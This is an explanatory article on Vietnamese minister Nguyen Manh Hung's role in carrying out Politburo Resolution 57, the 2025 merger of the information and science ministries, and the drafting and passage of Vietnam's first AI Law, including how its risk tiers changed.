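# Nguyen Manh Hung, Resolution 57 and Vietnam's 2025 ministry merger

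## What does Resolution 57 say about AI, and what part did Hung have in it?

Resolution 57 is a decision of the Politburo, the top decision-making body of the Communist Party of Vietnam, on science, technology, innovation and national digital transformation. To Lam, the Party's general secretary, signed it on 22 December 2024. In it, the Politburo made these fields the country's top development priority and set goals for artificial intelligence and many other technologies. Nguyen Manh Hung was responsible for carrying out much of the resolution. He was minister of information and communications when it was signed. The government then merged his ministry into the Ministry of Science and Technology, and he led the enlarged ministry from early 2025 until April 2026.

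Hung, a lieutenant general from the northern province of Phu Tho, came to politics from Viettel, the Vietnamese military's telecommunications group. He had been its general director since 1 March 2014, according to VGP's *New Secretary of MIC Party Committee named*, and had just become its chairman as well when the prime minister made him acting information minister in July 2018. His predecessor, Truong Minh Tuan, had lost the post in a scandal over the mobile operator MobiFone's bid for 95 percent of the television company Audio Visual Global. Investigators were looking into the bid, and Việt Nam News put the alleged loss to the state budget at nearly US$300 million. The National Assembly confirmed Hung on 24 October 2018 with 95.05 percent of the vote, as the Ministry of Information and Communications reported in *Minister of Information and Communications officially named* (2018). Abroad,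 Business Standard reported the appointment alongside the government's pressure on its critics in *Vietnam names new Information Minister amid silencing of dissent* (2018).

### From Party resolution to law

Although a Politburo resolution is not a law, Nguyen and Nguyen, who both work at Vietnam's state academy of social sciences, explain in *Responsive Centralism* (2025) that the Politburo's decisions bind the whole state apparatus. Party cells inside ministries, local governments and mass organisations enforce them. The government turns the Party's line into decrees and programmes, and ministries and provinces then write their own plans. For example, the Politburo adopted Resolution 52 on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2019, and in 2020 the prime minister issued a National Digital Transformation Programme that required every ministry and province to produce an action plan. Officials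 also have a personal reason to comply, because their annual reviews now include digital indicators that can affect promotion.

For Resolution 57 the Politburo wrote the timetable into the text. It told the Party's delegation in the National Assembly to lead the revision of the laws and the Party committee in the government to draw up an action programme. Between them they were to turn the resolution's policies into law, in the main, within 2025. (The National Assembly passed Resolution 193, which put some of the special mechanisms on trial, in February of that year, and the AI Law in December.)

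The Politburo also placed a new body, the Central Steering Committee, above the ministries. Decision 229 of 10 January 2025 gave it 19 members, with To Lam as head, according to VietnamPlus' *Central steering committee for sci-tech development, innovation, digital transformation set up* (2025). The committee proposes policies to the Politburo, supervises how Party organisations carry them out, and can direct those organisations to punish members who delay or obstruct the work. VGP's *Central Steering Committee for Science and Technology Development, Innovation and Digital Transformation* (2025) lists five deputy heads, starting with the prime minister. Hung was an ordinary member, as was Huynh Thanh Dat, who then led the science ministry. Hung ranked higher on the government's own steering committee for the same fields, which the prime minister set up later. He was one of its eight deputy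 chairs, as Việt Nam News reported in *Government steering committee set up to drive Việt Nam’s sci-tech, innovation development*. The Party reshuffled its committee in 2026, after Hung had left office.

### The targets

The Politburo set one ranking target for AI, which is for Vietnam to be among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. It named no index for measuring this. The spending targets are firmer. Spending on research and development should reach 2 percent of GDP. Tao Duc Thang, the head of Viettel, put this at about $9 billion a year, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Breakthrough in thinking on science-technology development, innovation, and digital transformation* (2025). At least 3 percent of the state budget should go each year to science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. At least 15 percent of the state's science budget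 should pay for research on "strategic technologies", which the state selects for priority funding and wants Vietnamese organisations to master.

The Government Portal's English translation, which VnEconomy published as *Politburo’s Resolution on science and technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2024), reads as if the 3 percent of the budget were part of the 2 percent of GDP. In the Vietnamese original, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Nghị quyết của Bộ Chính trị về đột phá phát triển* (2024), the two are separate commitments, and more than 60 percent of the research money is to come from outside the state, a share the Portal's translation omits.

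It is also unclear how much of an increase the 3 percent floor is. In an early 2025 interview with VietNamNet, Hung put the existing level at 2 percent of the budget. Báo Quảng Ninh quoted Nguyen Quan, a former science minister, as saying that Vietnam had already reached more than 3 percent. The two may have counted different things, but if Quan's figure is the right comparison, the new floor changes little.

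The resolution also sets a goal for the digital economy to make up at least 30 percent of GDP by 2030. Nguyen and Nguyen put its share at 18.3 percent in 2024. By 2030 Vietnam should also have at least five digital technology companies on a level with those of advanced countries, and rank in the world's top 50 for e-government. The 2020 programme had aimed for the same rank by 2025, and in 2024 Vietnam was 71st.

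The Politburo's vision for 2045 was a developed, high-income country with a digital economy worth at least half of GDP, a place in the world's top 30 for innovation and digital transformation, and at least ten top-tier digital companies. It also hoped to attract at least five more of the world's leading technology organisations and companies by then. The 2045 vision does not mention AI.

### The eight passages on AI

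The Vietnamese term for artificial intelligence, *trí tuệ nhân tạo*, occurs eight times in the resolution:

1. Vietnam should be in Southeast Asia's top three for AI research and development by 2030.
2. By the same year it should be gradually mastering a list of strategic and digital technologies. AI comes first, ahead of the internet of things, big data, cloud computing, blockchain, semiconductors and others.
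3. A new investment fund for strategic industries should give priority to AI, along with defence, space, energy, biotechnology, quantum technology and several more fields.
4. The country should "strongly" develop AI applications that draw on big data, in important sectors.
5. Special terms on citizenship, housing, land and pay should attract leading scientists and "chief engineers" who can run major national projects, the development of AI technology among them.
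6. Vietnam should build several advanced schools and centres that specialise in AI training.
7. Training programmes should make use of advanced technologies, especially AI.
8. Research cooperation with technologically advanced countries should concentrate on AI, biotechnology, quantum technology, semiconductors and atomic energy.

All eight passages treat AI as something to research, fund, teach, buy in or apply. None of them mentions a risk that AI might bring, imposes a duty on its developers or appoints a regulator. Resolution 57 covers science and technology as a whole, and in half of the passages AI is one entry in a longer list, so it would be a stretch to call the resolution an AI policy. The Politburo did include AI among the technologies that get priority for money, talent and legal exceptions.

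### Bans, sovereignty and harms

The resolution's best-known line, on making law for new technology, calls on lawmakers to get rid of the mindset of "if you can't manage it, then ban it", in the Government Portal's English translation. The original sentence also calls for lawmaking that both meets the needs of state management and encourages innovation. The Portal's translation keeps only the encouragement, which makes the Politburo seem keener on deregulation than it was. The legal publisher Thư Viện Pháp Luật's English version of the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Resolution of the Political Bureau on Breakthroughs in the Development of Science* (2024) includes both aims: legislative reform "must balance regulatory oversight with innovation encouragement".

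The concrete measures behind the slogan are fairly narrow. Companies may test new technologies under state supervision. If a test of a new technology or business model causes economic loss for "objective reasons" (roughly, causes outside the testers' control), the people and firms involved should be exempt from liability. The text has no similar exemption for other kinds of harm. The Politburo also accepted that research carries risk and takes time to produce results, and it asked for special mechanisms to buy technological secrets and copy advanced foreign technology.

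Hung interpreted these measures more broadly. He told VietNamNet that many countries prohibit things that new technology can already do, so if Vietnam allowed the experiments, the world's technology companies would bring their resources there. He proposed trials, limited in space and time, for "unknowns that we don't yet know how to manage" in special zones for technology and innovation. He also told VietNamNet that if seven research projects in ten succeed and three fall short without fraud or corruption, the overall result is positive.

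The resolution still gives control a large place, but over cyberspace and data rather than AI as such. National sovereignty in cyberspace, together with network and data security, is one of the five guiding principles, and the Politburo called these requirements "inseparable" from technological development. It also asked for large databases under Vietnamese sovereignty, Vietnamese social networks, a code of conduct for cyberspace and the use of digital technology in commanding the armed forces. The text covers harms only briefly, with half a sentence on minimising the negative effects of digital technology on society, in a passage mainly about digital culture and national identity, and another sentence on crime and online scams. It comes closest to AI safety in the part on foreign cooperation, where the Politburo wanted Vietnam to help write international rules for new technologies that ensure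 safety and mutual benefit. The Portal's English version omits the word "safety" there too.

### Who wrote it

According to VietNamNet, four bodies developed the resolution jointly: the science ministry under Huynh Thanh Dat, the information ministry under Hung, the Party's Central Economic Commission and the Party Central Office. To Lam signed it on the Politburo's behalf. No known published account shows which body drafted which part, or credits Hung personally with a passage or an idea in the resolution.

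A good deal of the resolution concerns the information technology sector, including 5G coverage, data centres, shared digital platforms and domestic digital companies. Nguyen and Nguyen call the information ministry the "chief architect" of policy for that sector, so Hung's officials probably supplied much of this material. But that is a guess from the subject matter, and even if it is right, it would be evidence of the ministry's role more than of Hung's own.

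Hung came closest to claiming authorship in the first part of the VietNamNet interview, where he said that "we put forth the view" that a country's institutions should count as a competitive advantage. That idea appears in the heading of the resolution's second group of tasks. By "we", Hung could have meant his ministry, all four drafting bodies or the leadership in general, and he was by then a minister promoting a policy that the Party had already adopted. In the same answer he said the resolution called institutions the "bottleneck of bottlenecks", a phrase that does not occur in it, so his wording is weak evidence of his part in the drafting.

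In the resolution's first weeks, other officials did more than Hung to explain it publicly. When the Party presented it to officials at a national conference on 13 January 2025, Thai Thanh Quy, deputy head of the Central Economic Commission, summed up the record of earlier policy, as VietNamNet reported in *Resolution No. 57 charts Vietnam’s path to prosperity through innovation*. In a long Báo Quảng Ninh article the next day, Bui The Duy, a deputy science minister, explained that earlier Party documents had covered the same fields broadly, while this one targeted the institutional obstacles. Hung appears in that article in a single sentence, expressing confidence.

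Researchers who have written about these policies focus on To Lam, the Party's general secretary, rather than on Hung. Nguyen Khac Giang (2025), in *Vietnam's New Industrial Policy Under To Lam*, treats the country's new industrial strategy as To Lam's own. Nguyen and Nguyen point to a 2024 article in which To Lam presented digital transformation as the main force developing what Marxists call the productive forces, and through them the relations of production. The first guiding principle of Resolution 57 uses the same two terms for the same purpose. Every Party writer knows these terms, so the similarity doesn't show who drafted the resolution, but it is consistent with the view that the general secretary set the direction.

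### The government's action programme

Hung's part is a little easier to see in the government's action programme for the resolution, issued as Resolution 03/NQ-CP on 9 January 2025, eighteen days after To Lam signed Resolution 57. VietnamPlus' *Government action program to promote science, technology, national digital transformation* describes seven groups of tasks and mentions AI in two of them, on infrastructure and on the work of state and Party bodies. The government promised a stronger legal framework to speed up the adoption of AI, and at least five projects by 2030 in areas such as semiconductors, AI and smart factories. It also planned to use AI to analyse disasters, respond to climate change, protect the environment and give early warning of threats to national security.

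In the third part of his interview with VietNamNet, Hung said that in designing this programme "we" had expanded the group it would support, "including 5 million business households, farmer households, and cooperatives". The documents partly support his account. The Politburo's text singles out small and medium-sized enterprises for help and mentions neither household businesses nor cooperatives, while the government's programme, in VietnamPlus's summary, names both. Someone therefore expanded the group between December and January, but it is again uncertain whether Hung did, because a spokesman for the science ministry told VietNamNet that the ministries had drafted their proposal for the programme jointly. The addition also concerned help with going digital in general, not AI in particular.

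Resolution 57 provides for the state to assign major digital tasks to technology firms, and Hung used mastering AI as his example. He told VietNamNet that a large company given this task could turn the result into a service. A small firm would then rent it for 500,000 dong a month and build applications on it, instead of spending 100 billion dong to develop the technology itself. He also expected companies the size of Viettel or FPT, Vietnam's largest IT firm, to give up their minor contracts to smaller firms once they had such work. Viettel, FPT and other large companies had already committed themselves to mastering particular core technologies, including generative AI, at a national technology forum that To Lam attended on 15 January 2025. Hung described this to VietNamNet as a first step in implementing the resolution.

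By 11 February, Dat's science ministry had broken the programme down into 14 targets and seven groups of tasks for its own use, Báo Trà Vinh (2025) reported. On 1 April, when Hung was already heading the merged ministry, the government amended and updated the whole programme with a new resolution, 71/NQ-CP. According to the State Bank of Vietnam, the resolution's stated purpose included giving ministries and provinces specific tasks on which to base their own plans.

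## What did the merger change in who makes AI policy?

Before 2025, no single Vietnamese ministry was in charge of AI. The government's main AI document was the national strategy of 26 January 2021, Decision 127/QD-TTg, which the prime minister issued "at the proposal of the Minister of Science and Technology". It aimed to place Vietnam among the top five ASEAN countries for AI by 2025 and the top four by 2030, according to the translation published as the Ministry of Science and Technology's *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021). Resolution 57 raised the 2030 goal to the top three.

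The prime minister divided the work among at least ten ministries. The science ministry got most of the research, including basic AI research, the reverse engineering of foreign technology, key laboratories and innovation centres. It also had to write the rules on industrial property in AI. The information ministry was responsible for many of the other rules and much of the infrastructure, including legislation on electronic transactions, data sharing and sandboxes (trials under separate, looser rules), technical standards for AI products, and open government databases. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was responsible for AI-related law on privacy, human rights and public order, and for the cybersecurity of AI activities.

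These jobs overlapped a good deal. The science and information ministries were both supposed to promote domestic platforms for high-performance and cloud computing, support AI training and encourage the development of Vietnamese AI products. The defence and public security ministries each had orders to build a national centre for big data and high-performance computing. The information ministry probably had the stronger position on regulation, because it ran telecoms and the national digital transformation programme and was drafting the Digital Technology Industry Law. Nguyen and Nguyen, drawing on comparative research by Benno Ndulu and colleagues, argue that digital reform tends to fragment when agencies compete for authority and budgets, and that it needs a "champion" with a clear mandate. The science and information ministries were both candidates for that role in AI policy.

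### From Party plan to working ministry

On 25 November 2024, the Party's Central Committee approved a plan to shrink the government, according to DW's *Vietnam plans bold reforms to streamline ministries* (2024). On 1 December, Le Minh Hung, who then headed the Party's Organisation Commission and later became prime minister, told a conference that the information ministry would merge with the science ministry. Minh Hue reported in *Vietnam's number of ministries to drop by 5 in major reshuffle* (2024) that some of the information ministry's duties would go to other bodies.

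The two ministries worked out the details in a joint steering committee, which first met on 10 December. The next day they told Deputy Prime Minister Ho Duc Phoc that they had agreed to go from 48 units to 34 and to keep staffing balanced between the two sides, according to Phạm's *Merge the original status of the Ministry of Information and Communications*. The name was harder to settle. One of the government's first suggestions was "Ministry of Digital Transformation, Science, Technology, and Communications", according to VietNamNet's *Two ministries merge to drive digital transformation and efficiency*. Phoc wanted something short and easy to remember, such as "Ministry of Technology and Communications". The merged ministry kept the science ministry's name.

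The Central Committee adopted the merger at its plenum of 23–24 January 2025. On 18 February, the National Assembly approved the new government structure in the morning and Hung as minister, by secret ballot, in the afternoon. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Significant restructuring of Vietnam government underway* (2025) identifies the legal basis as National Assembly Resolution 176/2025/QH15 and the new Law on Government Organisation.

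Huynh Thanh Dat, the science minister, had lost his post by then. On 17 February the Politburo made him a deputy head of the Party's commission for propaganda and mass mobilisation, VietNamNet reported. No known source explains why the Party chose Hung over Dat, and the other mergers followed no clear rule. According to VietNamNet's list of the appointments, the finance and home affairs ministers kept their posts, but the transport minister, like Hung, took over a merged ministry that kept the other ministry's name, in his case construction.

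The merged ministry began work on 1 March. Hung had five deputies, of whom Pham Duc Long and Bui Hoang Phuong came from the information ministry. On 2 March the government issued Decree 55, which defined the ministry's functions with effect from 1 March. Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung signed it, formally at Hung's proposal as minister of science and technology. Hung therefore had a documented part in defining his own powers, though ministers routinely make such proposals. On 6 March he gave the heads of the new units their letters of appointment.

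### The ministry's powers over AI

The term "artificial intelligence" does not occur in Decree 55, which the Vietnamese government's *Nghị định quy định chức năng, nhiệm vụ, quyền hạn* (2025) sets out in full. The ministry's authority over AI came from several broader functions:

- **Strategic technologies.** The ministry manages them on the state's behalf and designs the policies and programmes to develop them.
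- **The digital technology industry.** It prepares strategies and incentives for the industry, semiconductors included, and publishes lists of key products.
- **Research.** It runs national research programmes, gives guidance on commissioning projects or assigning them directly, and proposes how much of the state budget should go to science and technology.
- **Digital transformation and digital government.** It oversees data sharing between state bodies, lists the platforms they should share and assigns work to digital technology firms.
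- **Standards, intellectual property and electronic transactions.** It drafts or issues rules in all three fields.

The first of these covers AI most clearly, because the Politburo had put AI at the top of its list of strategic and digital technologies. The Vietnamese government's (2025) draft decision of May 2025 to amend the 2021 strategy made the connection explicit by adding the words "strategic technology" to the description of AI. The ministry could also submit draft laws and national strategies in all its fields. One minister could now propose both the research strategy and the law for the industry, which had previously required two ministers.

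The merger changed less below the minister. Decree 55 created 25 units, none of them specifically for AI. The science ministry's Department of High Technology, which had published the English version of the 2021 strategy, merged with another of that ministry's departments, according to Minh Hạnh in *The Ministry of Science and Technology announces the decision on organization*. The information ministry's department for the technology industry continued under a new name, and digital transformation had its own agency. So officials for AI research and for the AI industry had the same minister but still worked in different departments. The decree that replaced Decree 55 on 1 July 2026, after Hung had left, does refer to a Department of Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence, Vân Trường reported in *The Ministry of Science and Technology has 25 units*.

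One of the ministry's coordinating powers changed almost immediately. Under Decree 55, the ministry was the standing office of the National Committee on Digital Transformation, and so the contact point for other ministries and the provinces. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (2025) reported that on 13 March the prime minister combined that committee with the bodies for administrative reform and for Project 06 (on population data and digital identity) to form a new steering committee under his leadership. Hung became one of its deputy chairs.

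### What the information ministry lost

Press and publishing, which Hung's old ministry had overseen, went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism instead of the merged ministry. VietNamNet had published an argument against this, on the grounds that supervising the press now depends on digital infrastructure and tools such as AI. VietNamNet had an interest because it belonged to the information ministry, and Decree 55 provided for its transfer to the Ministry of Ethnic and Religious Affairs. The merged ministry kept the other newspaper, VnExpress.

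Responsibility for network information security moved to the Ministry of Public Security. Pham Duc Long signed the handover on 28 February, and the police's cybersecurity department took over the next day, according to Hương Nha's *The Ministry of Public Security is tasked with ensuring network information security*. The transfer included ten administrative procedures, such as licensing companies to sell or import security products. Long said the government wanted centralised management and better protection of national security in cyberspace.

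The World and Vietnam Report's *Cybersecurity protection function handed over to Public Security Ministry* confirms that cybersecurity passed to the Ministry of Public Security. Under Decree 55, the information ministry's old security department had at most three months to settle its affairs. Rahmat Lim & Partners, a law firm, wrote in July 2025 that cybersecurity had passed to the merged ministry, which looks like a mistake. The merged ministry did keep responsibility for the safety of telecoms infrastructure, but it has to work with the police on information security in telecoms.

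The merger simplified the division of AI policy work between ministries but did not end it. The merged ministry had most of the means of promoting AI and was responsible for standards and much of the legislation. The Ministry of Public Security was already responsible for privacy and public order under the 2021 strategy, and it now took on network security as well.

### Why the Party merged the two ministries

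The merger fits Resolution 57 well, because the Politburo called for unified state management of science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and the merged ministry covered all four. But the merger can't have been a response to the published resolution, because Le Minh Hung announced it three weeks before To Lam signed the text. Officials were presumably preparing both at the same time.

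The immediate cause of the merger was a restructuring of the whole government. VGP's *Party Central Committee's Conclusion on streamlining political system's apparatus* (2025) lists it as one of five mergers between ministries, alongside finance with planning and transport with construction. Rahmat Lim & Partners trace the programme to the Party's Resolution 18 of 2017, which the leadership revived in late 2024. DW reported that To Lam justified the programme by calling institutions "the bottleneck of bottlenecks", the phrase Hung later attributed to Resolution 57. Nguyen Khac Giang told DW that the main goals were to modernise the state and streamline a bloated bureaucracy. David Brown, a former US diplomat in Vietnam, also saw a political motive, and said To Lam was "intent on putting people he trusts in key jobs". Brown was speaking of the restructuring in general, so his remark isn't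 evidence about Hung's appointment.

So the Party was merging ministries because of the restructuring, and it probably chose this pair because of the digital agenda. According to Minh Hue's account of the December announcement, the new ministry's purpose was to manage "science, technology, and digital transformation". The split of the information ministry also supports this explanation, since its press work, which fitted that purpose least, went elsewhere.

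No known source credits Hung with the decision to merge the ministries. Bui Hoang Phuong, then a deputy information minister, told Phoc on 11 December that the two ministries had "agreed" to merge, but the Party had announced the merger ten days earlier. Hung was one of many members of the Central Committee that adopted it. His documented contribution was carrying out the merger, and Phoc praised both ministers for coordinating well and being willing to accept losses.

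### What Hung said the merger was for

Hung consistently said the merger was meant to bring research closer to the companies that could use it. On 1 March he said that 74,000 digital technology firms, formerly under the information ministry, would now have direct access to scientific research, according to VietNamNet (2025). (In December, Phuong had put the number at more than 50,000.) Also on 1 March, he called the change "not merely a structural merger" but a fusion of expertise and methods, as quoted in VietNamNet's *Two deputy ministers appointed to Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology*.

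He also tied the ministry closely to Resolution 57. At the information ministry's last annual review, he compared the resolution to Resolution 10, the Party's farm reform of the 1980s. In his view, both rested on the principles of managing by objectives rather than methods, leaving decisions to the people who do the work and letting them share in the gains.

In his speech of 6 March, Hung told staff that the merger was strategic and offered a chance of new breakthroughs at twice the scale, and that the ministry was the core force for carrying out Resolution 57, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Bộ KH&CN với trọng trách lớn lao sẽ tiếp tục sứ mệnh* (2025). The two ministries had been of similar size, with 26 and 22 units, so "twice" was fair before any cuts. He said the ministry would concentrate more on "technology" because "we" had long paid a lot of attention to "science". He also claimed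 that 82 percent of innovation is digital. AI does not appear in the published account of the speech.

### Costs

Scientists had some reason to worry about that speech, since a former telecoms executive was taking over their ministry, but there is little evidence that basic science suffered. The ministry later promised to keep the share of the budget for basic and social science stable at 15–20 percent from 2025 to 2030, according to VJST, the ministry's own journal. In July 2025 Hung complained that too little money was reaching research. The state had added 25,000 billion dong that year for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and ministries and provinces had registered 80 percent of it for buildings and machines, VietNamNet reported. That problem started more with the bodies spending the money than with Hung's ministry, and it doesn't show that a telecoms outlook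 was crowding out science.

The reorganisation was quick. Hung said after a month that the organisation was basically stable, according to VnExpress' *Phó thủ tướng nêu 5 xu hướng tác động mạnh*. In VJST's *Merging of two Ministries sets new foundation for Vietnamese science and technology* (2026), the ministry reported cutting its units from 75 to 41 in its first year, or by about 45 percent. Staff numbers fell by only 9 percent, from just over 6,900 to about 6,289, through transfers, retirements and changes to posts. These totals can't be compared with VietNamNet's February 2025 figures of 26 units and 3,384 staff for the merged ministry, because the two counts must have covered different sets of organisations.

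Hung's deputies acknowledged at the anniversary meeting that staff had faced "immense pressure" because they had to reorganise while taking on many new tasks. It is hard to tell whether this delayed their work. The ministry said it had finished 1,447 of 1,686 assigned tasks on schedule, which it gave as about 71 percent, but 1,447 is 86 percent of 1,686. It also counted ten laws among the documents it had completed that year, so the merger evidently didn't stop its legislative work.

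All of these figures come from the ministry, and no known independent study has measured the merger's negative effects. DW warned in December 2024 of short-term disruption and thousands of affected jobs, but it was forecasting effects across the whole government, before the merged ministry existed.

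## How did Hung turn the resolution into AI measures?

On 19 February 2025, ten days before the merged ministry began work, the National Assembly passed Resolution 193, the first legal measure under Resolution 57. It introduced special rules for research and digital projects on a trial basis. Hung told an industry gathering in Hanoi the same day that officials had drafted it in one week, with "wartime urgency", according to VietNamNet (2025).

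The surviving drafts fit his account. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology traced the proposal to a Government Office letter of 7 February about incentives for carrying out Resolution 57, in *Đề nghị xây dựng Nghị quyết của Quốc hội* (2025). The early draft, *Về thí điểm một số chính sách để tháo gỡ vướng mắc* (2025), was written in the name of Vietnam's National Assembly and covered only science, technology and innovation. Ngày mới Online (2025) reported that when the Assembly's Standing Committee discussed the text on 13 February, its title also included national digital transformation.

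Huynh Thanh Dat still led the science ministry when it started the resolution. Hung's officials probably supplied much of the digital part, because most of that part concerns telecoms and shared government platforms, which the information ministry handled. VnExpress reported that Hung was also explaining the research rules before the vote. The two ministries evidently produced a joint text before they had finished merging.

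Hung expected the government's guidelines within another week, but the Government of Vietnam's *Decree No. 88/2025/ND-CP* (2025) did not come out until 13 April, almost eight weeks after the vote.

### Research risk, ownership and the missing computing centre

Hung said that under the rule on research risk, researchers whose project failed would not have to return the money and would face no civil liability. The rule was narrower, covering only damage to the state from publicly funded projects, and only if the researchers had followed the procedures throughout, according to SGGP's *VN determinedly attracts all possible resources for science-technology growth*.

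Research institutions could also keep ownership of state-funded results and sell them. Hung said the researchers would receive 30 percent of the revenue and the institution 70 percent, while the state would benefit through taxes. This applied to all research, including AI research.

The trial of these rules lasted just over seven months. The National Assembly's official consolidated text, *Về thí điểm một số cơ chế, chính sách đặc biệt* (2025), shows that a new science law of 27 June repealed all seven research articles from 1 October. The new law still provides for sharing profits from research, in an article that also covers some projects assigned since January 2023.

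The digital chapter stayed in force. Its five articles cover:

- central funding for shared digital platforms, and contracts without competitive bidding for many state digital projects in 2025 and 2026;
- a subsidy of 15 percent of average equipment costs for telecoms companies that put at least 20,000 new 5G stations into use by the end of 2025;
- faster procedures for undersea cables;
- a trial of low-orbit satellite services, with no limit on foreign ownership;
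- up to 10,000 billion dong towards the country's first chip factory for research, training and specialised production.

Hung had proposed an AI computing centre on 11 February, but this chapter doesn't mention AI, and he did not include the centre when he went through the resolution's measures on 19 February. The proposal seems to have been dropped in the eight days between. He returned to the idea in September, promising a national AI supercomputing centre.

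### From a chapter to a separate law

Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI were a chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law, which the information ministry had been drafting before the merger. The Assembly passed the law on 14 June 2025, according to the list of laws in the Ministry of Justice's *Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ*. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that few of Vietnam's neighbours had included AI in their laws by then.

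By late August, the government had decided to replace that chapter and told the merged ministry to draft a separate AI law. On 15 September, Hung promised the law by the end of the year, as reported in VGP's *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025). The ministry published its draft in late September and gave the public about three weeks to comment, until 20 October, the day the Assembly's session opened.

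Baker McKenzie said the law was meant to create a single, comprehensive regime and fill gaps in the existing laws. Hung also had a broader aim, calling the law a declaration of "the national vision". It is unclear whether he asked for the separate law or the government assigned it to him.

The merger probably made the switch easier. If a separate science ministry had wanted its own AI law, it would have had to persuade the information ministry to give up a chapter that the Assembly had only just passed. By August Hung was responsible for both subjects, so his ministry could replace the chapter without that argument. There is no direct evidence that the two ministries would have disagreed, though, and the government was in such a hurry that it might have overruled them anyway.

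The first draft borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act. It sorted AI systems by risk and divided duties among developers, providers, deployers, importers and users. Providers of general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as chatbots, would have had to keep technical documentation, respect intellectual property and reduce risks. The most powerful models would also have needed adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them fail), cybersecurity measures and incident reports. Unlike the EU, the ministry combined these duties with a development fund, tax breaks for AI clusters and looser rules for companies testing new products.

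Hung presented the bill to the Assembly on 21 November. According to VietNamNet, providers would classify their own systems before release, take responsibility for the accuracy of the classification and notify the ministry of any medium- or high-risk system. Serious violations could bring fines of up to 2 percent of the previous year's revenue, or up to 2 percent of global revenue for repeat offenders. The bill also treated high-risk AI as a "source of extreme danger", so a provider or operator might have to pay compensation even if it was not at fault.

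### Objections and the vote

Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the Assembly's science, technology and environment committee, broadly supported the bill. But the committee wanted mandatory cybersecurity and data protection rules for national AI infrastructure. It also asked who would be liable when an AI system caused harm, especially if the provider was abroad. It wanted the law to distinguish deliberate violations from negligence and from unforeseeable technical limits.

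Other deputies wanted changes or clearer rules on the AI fund, the national AI committee, vulnerable groups, employment and the teaching of AI, as Nam Anh (2025) reported in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted*. Le Minh Hoan, a vice chairman of the Assembly, called the bill "pioneering" and asked the government to consider the deputies' opinions.

Hung's answers come mainly from the report he presented before the vote on 10 December, which VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarised:

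- **The fund.** It stayed, with special financial mechanisms.
- **The national committee.** The government dropped it. In the September draft, a national AI commission would have shared powers of inspection and intervention with Hung's ministry. In the final version the government oversees AI and the ministry is the lead coordinator.
- **Vulnerable groups.** The November bill already banned AI systems that exploit children or the elderly. After the vote, VietnamPlus' *Resolution No.57* reported that this ban was in the law and that AI products for children would have to meet higher safety standards. A national ethics framework, still to come, would define those standards.

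Neither account includes a reply from Hung on jobs or teaching. The change to the committee suited his ministry, which no longer had to share its role with a separate commission, but it isn't clear that Hung pushed for it.

Of the 434 deputies who voted, 429 approved the law, or 98.8 percent. VietnamPlus reported 90.7 percent because the Assembly calculates the share from all its deputies, including those who are absent. Working back from the day's other results gives a total of 473 deputies, so 39 did not vote.

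### What changed between the draft and the law

The enacted law has three levels of risk, down from four in the draft. The table combines the September and November drafts, as Baker McKenzie and VietNamNet described them, and compares them with the law as Baker McKenzie and VietnamPlus summarised it.

| Level | Draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Complete ban on the system | No such level, but a list of prohibited acts |
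| High | Risk assessment, human oversight, registration and incident reports | Periodic audits, and conformity assessment for systems the prime minister selects |
| Medium | Transparency, labelling and notice to the ministry | Reports, sample audits or independent assessments |
| Low | Voluntary standards | Checks after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires them |

Much of what the top level covered is still illegal despite its removal. The law now bans certain acts instead of putting whole systems in a forbidden class. These acts include seriously harmful deception with fake people or events, and forged content likely to do serious harm to national security. Some limits on surveillance may have been lost, since the September draft restricted real-time biometric identification in public places and Baker McKenzie's list of the main prohibitions in the final law doesn't include it.

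The rules on general-purpose models look like a bigger loss. Hung said after the vote that the law governs AI applications, how people use them and the resulting risks, rather than the models themselves, because models change too quickly. Baker McKenzie's summary of the enacted law also lists no special duties for powerful models. The law still covers people who build models. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, trains or fine-tunes all or part of a model, and it prohibits training on data obtained in breach of other laws.

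The prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems and can update it in "real time" without going back to the Assembly. Hung's ministry defended this as a way to keep the law from becoming obsolete, but it also meant companies couldn't tell from the law alone which systems would face the strictest rules.

The enacted law set a tighter timetable than the September draft. Under the draft, the full duties for high-risk systems would have started in July 2027, and systems already in use would have had until 2029 to comply. The enacted law took effect on 1 March 2026. It gives most existing systems until 1 March 2027, and those in health, education and finance until 1 September 2027. The chapter in the Digital Technology Industry Law, due to start on 1 January 2026, was therefore in force for at most two months.

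### The strategy update

In September 2025, Hung also promised to update the 2021 national AI strategy by the end of the year. His ministry had already started, as the government's draft decision to amend the strategy dated from May. On 5 December he was still promising both the AI Law and the updated strategy by the end of the year. The Assembly passed the law five days later, but there is no known decision issuing the updated strategy in 2025, or afterwards while Hung was minister, so he probably did not keep this promise.

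### Hung's case for AI

Hung explained his reasons most fully in a 15 September speech, *AI supports, but does not replace human thinking, values, and responsibilities* (2025), and a 5 December essay, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (2025). The essay repeats most of the speech, so the two are better evidence of his public message than of how his thinking developed.

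Hung argued that traditional growth stops near 7 percent a year and that the next three percentage points have to come from technology. The total matches the double-digit growth that he named in both texts as a goal for AI, though his argument is about technology in general.

He also called AI "intellectual infrastructure", comparable to electricity, telecoms or the internet. If AI is infrastructure, the state has a reason to build computing centres, open up data and spread basic skills, as it once did with literacy. Hung wanted every Vietnamese person to have a digital assistant. In December he added that only officials of ministerial rank and above used to have assistants, at a cost of thousands of dollars, but an ordinary citizen could now have one for $10. He claimed this would at least double "social intelligence", but did not say how to measure it.

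Hung accepted that global platforms such as ChatGPT would remain, but he wanted important specialised applications to run on national infrastructure. He saw technology as global and data as local, so he thought Vietnamese firms could compete by combining open-source AI with their own data and knowledge of local problems. This approach is more realistic than trying to outspend the leading American companies, although it leaves Vietnam dependent on the models foreign developers choose to release.

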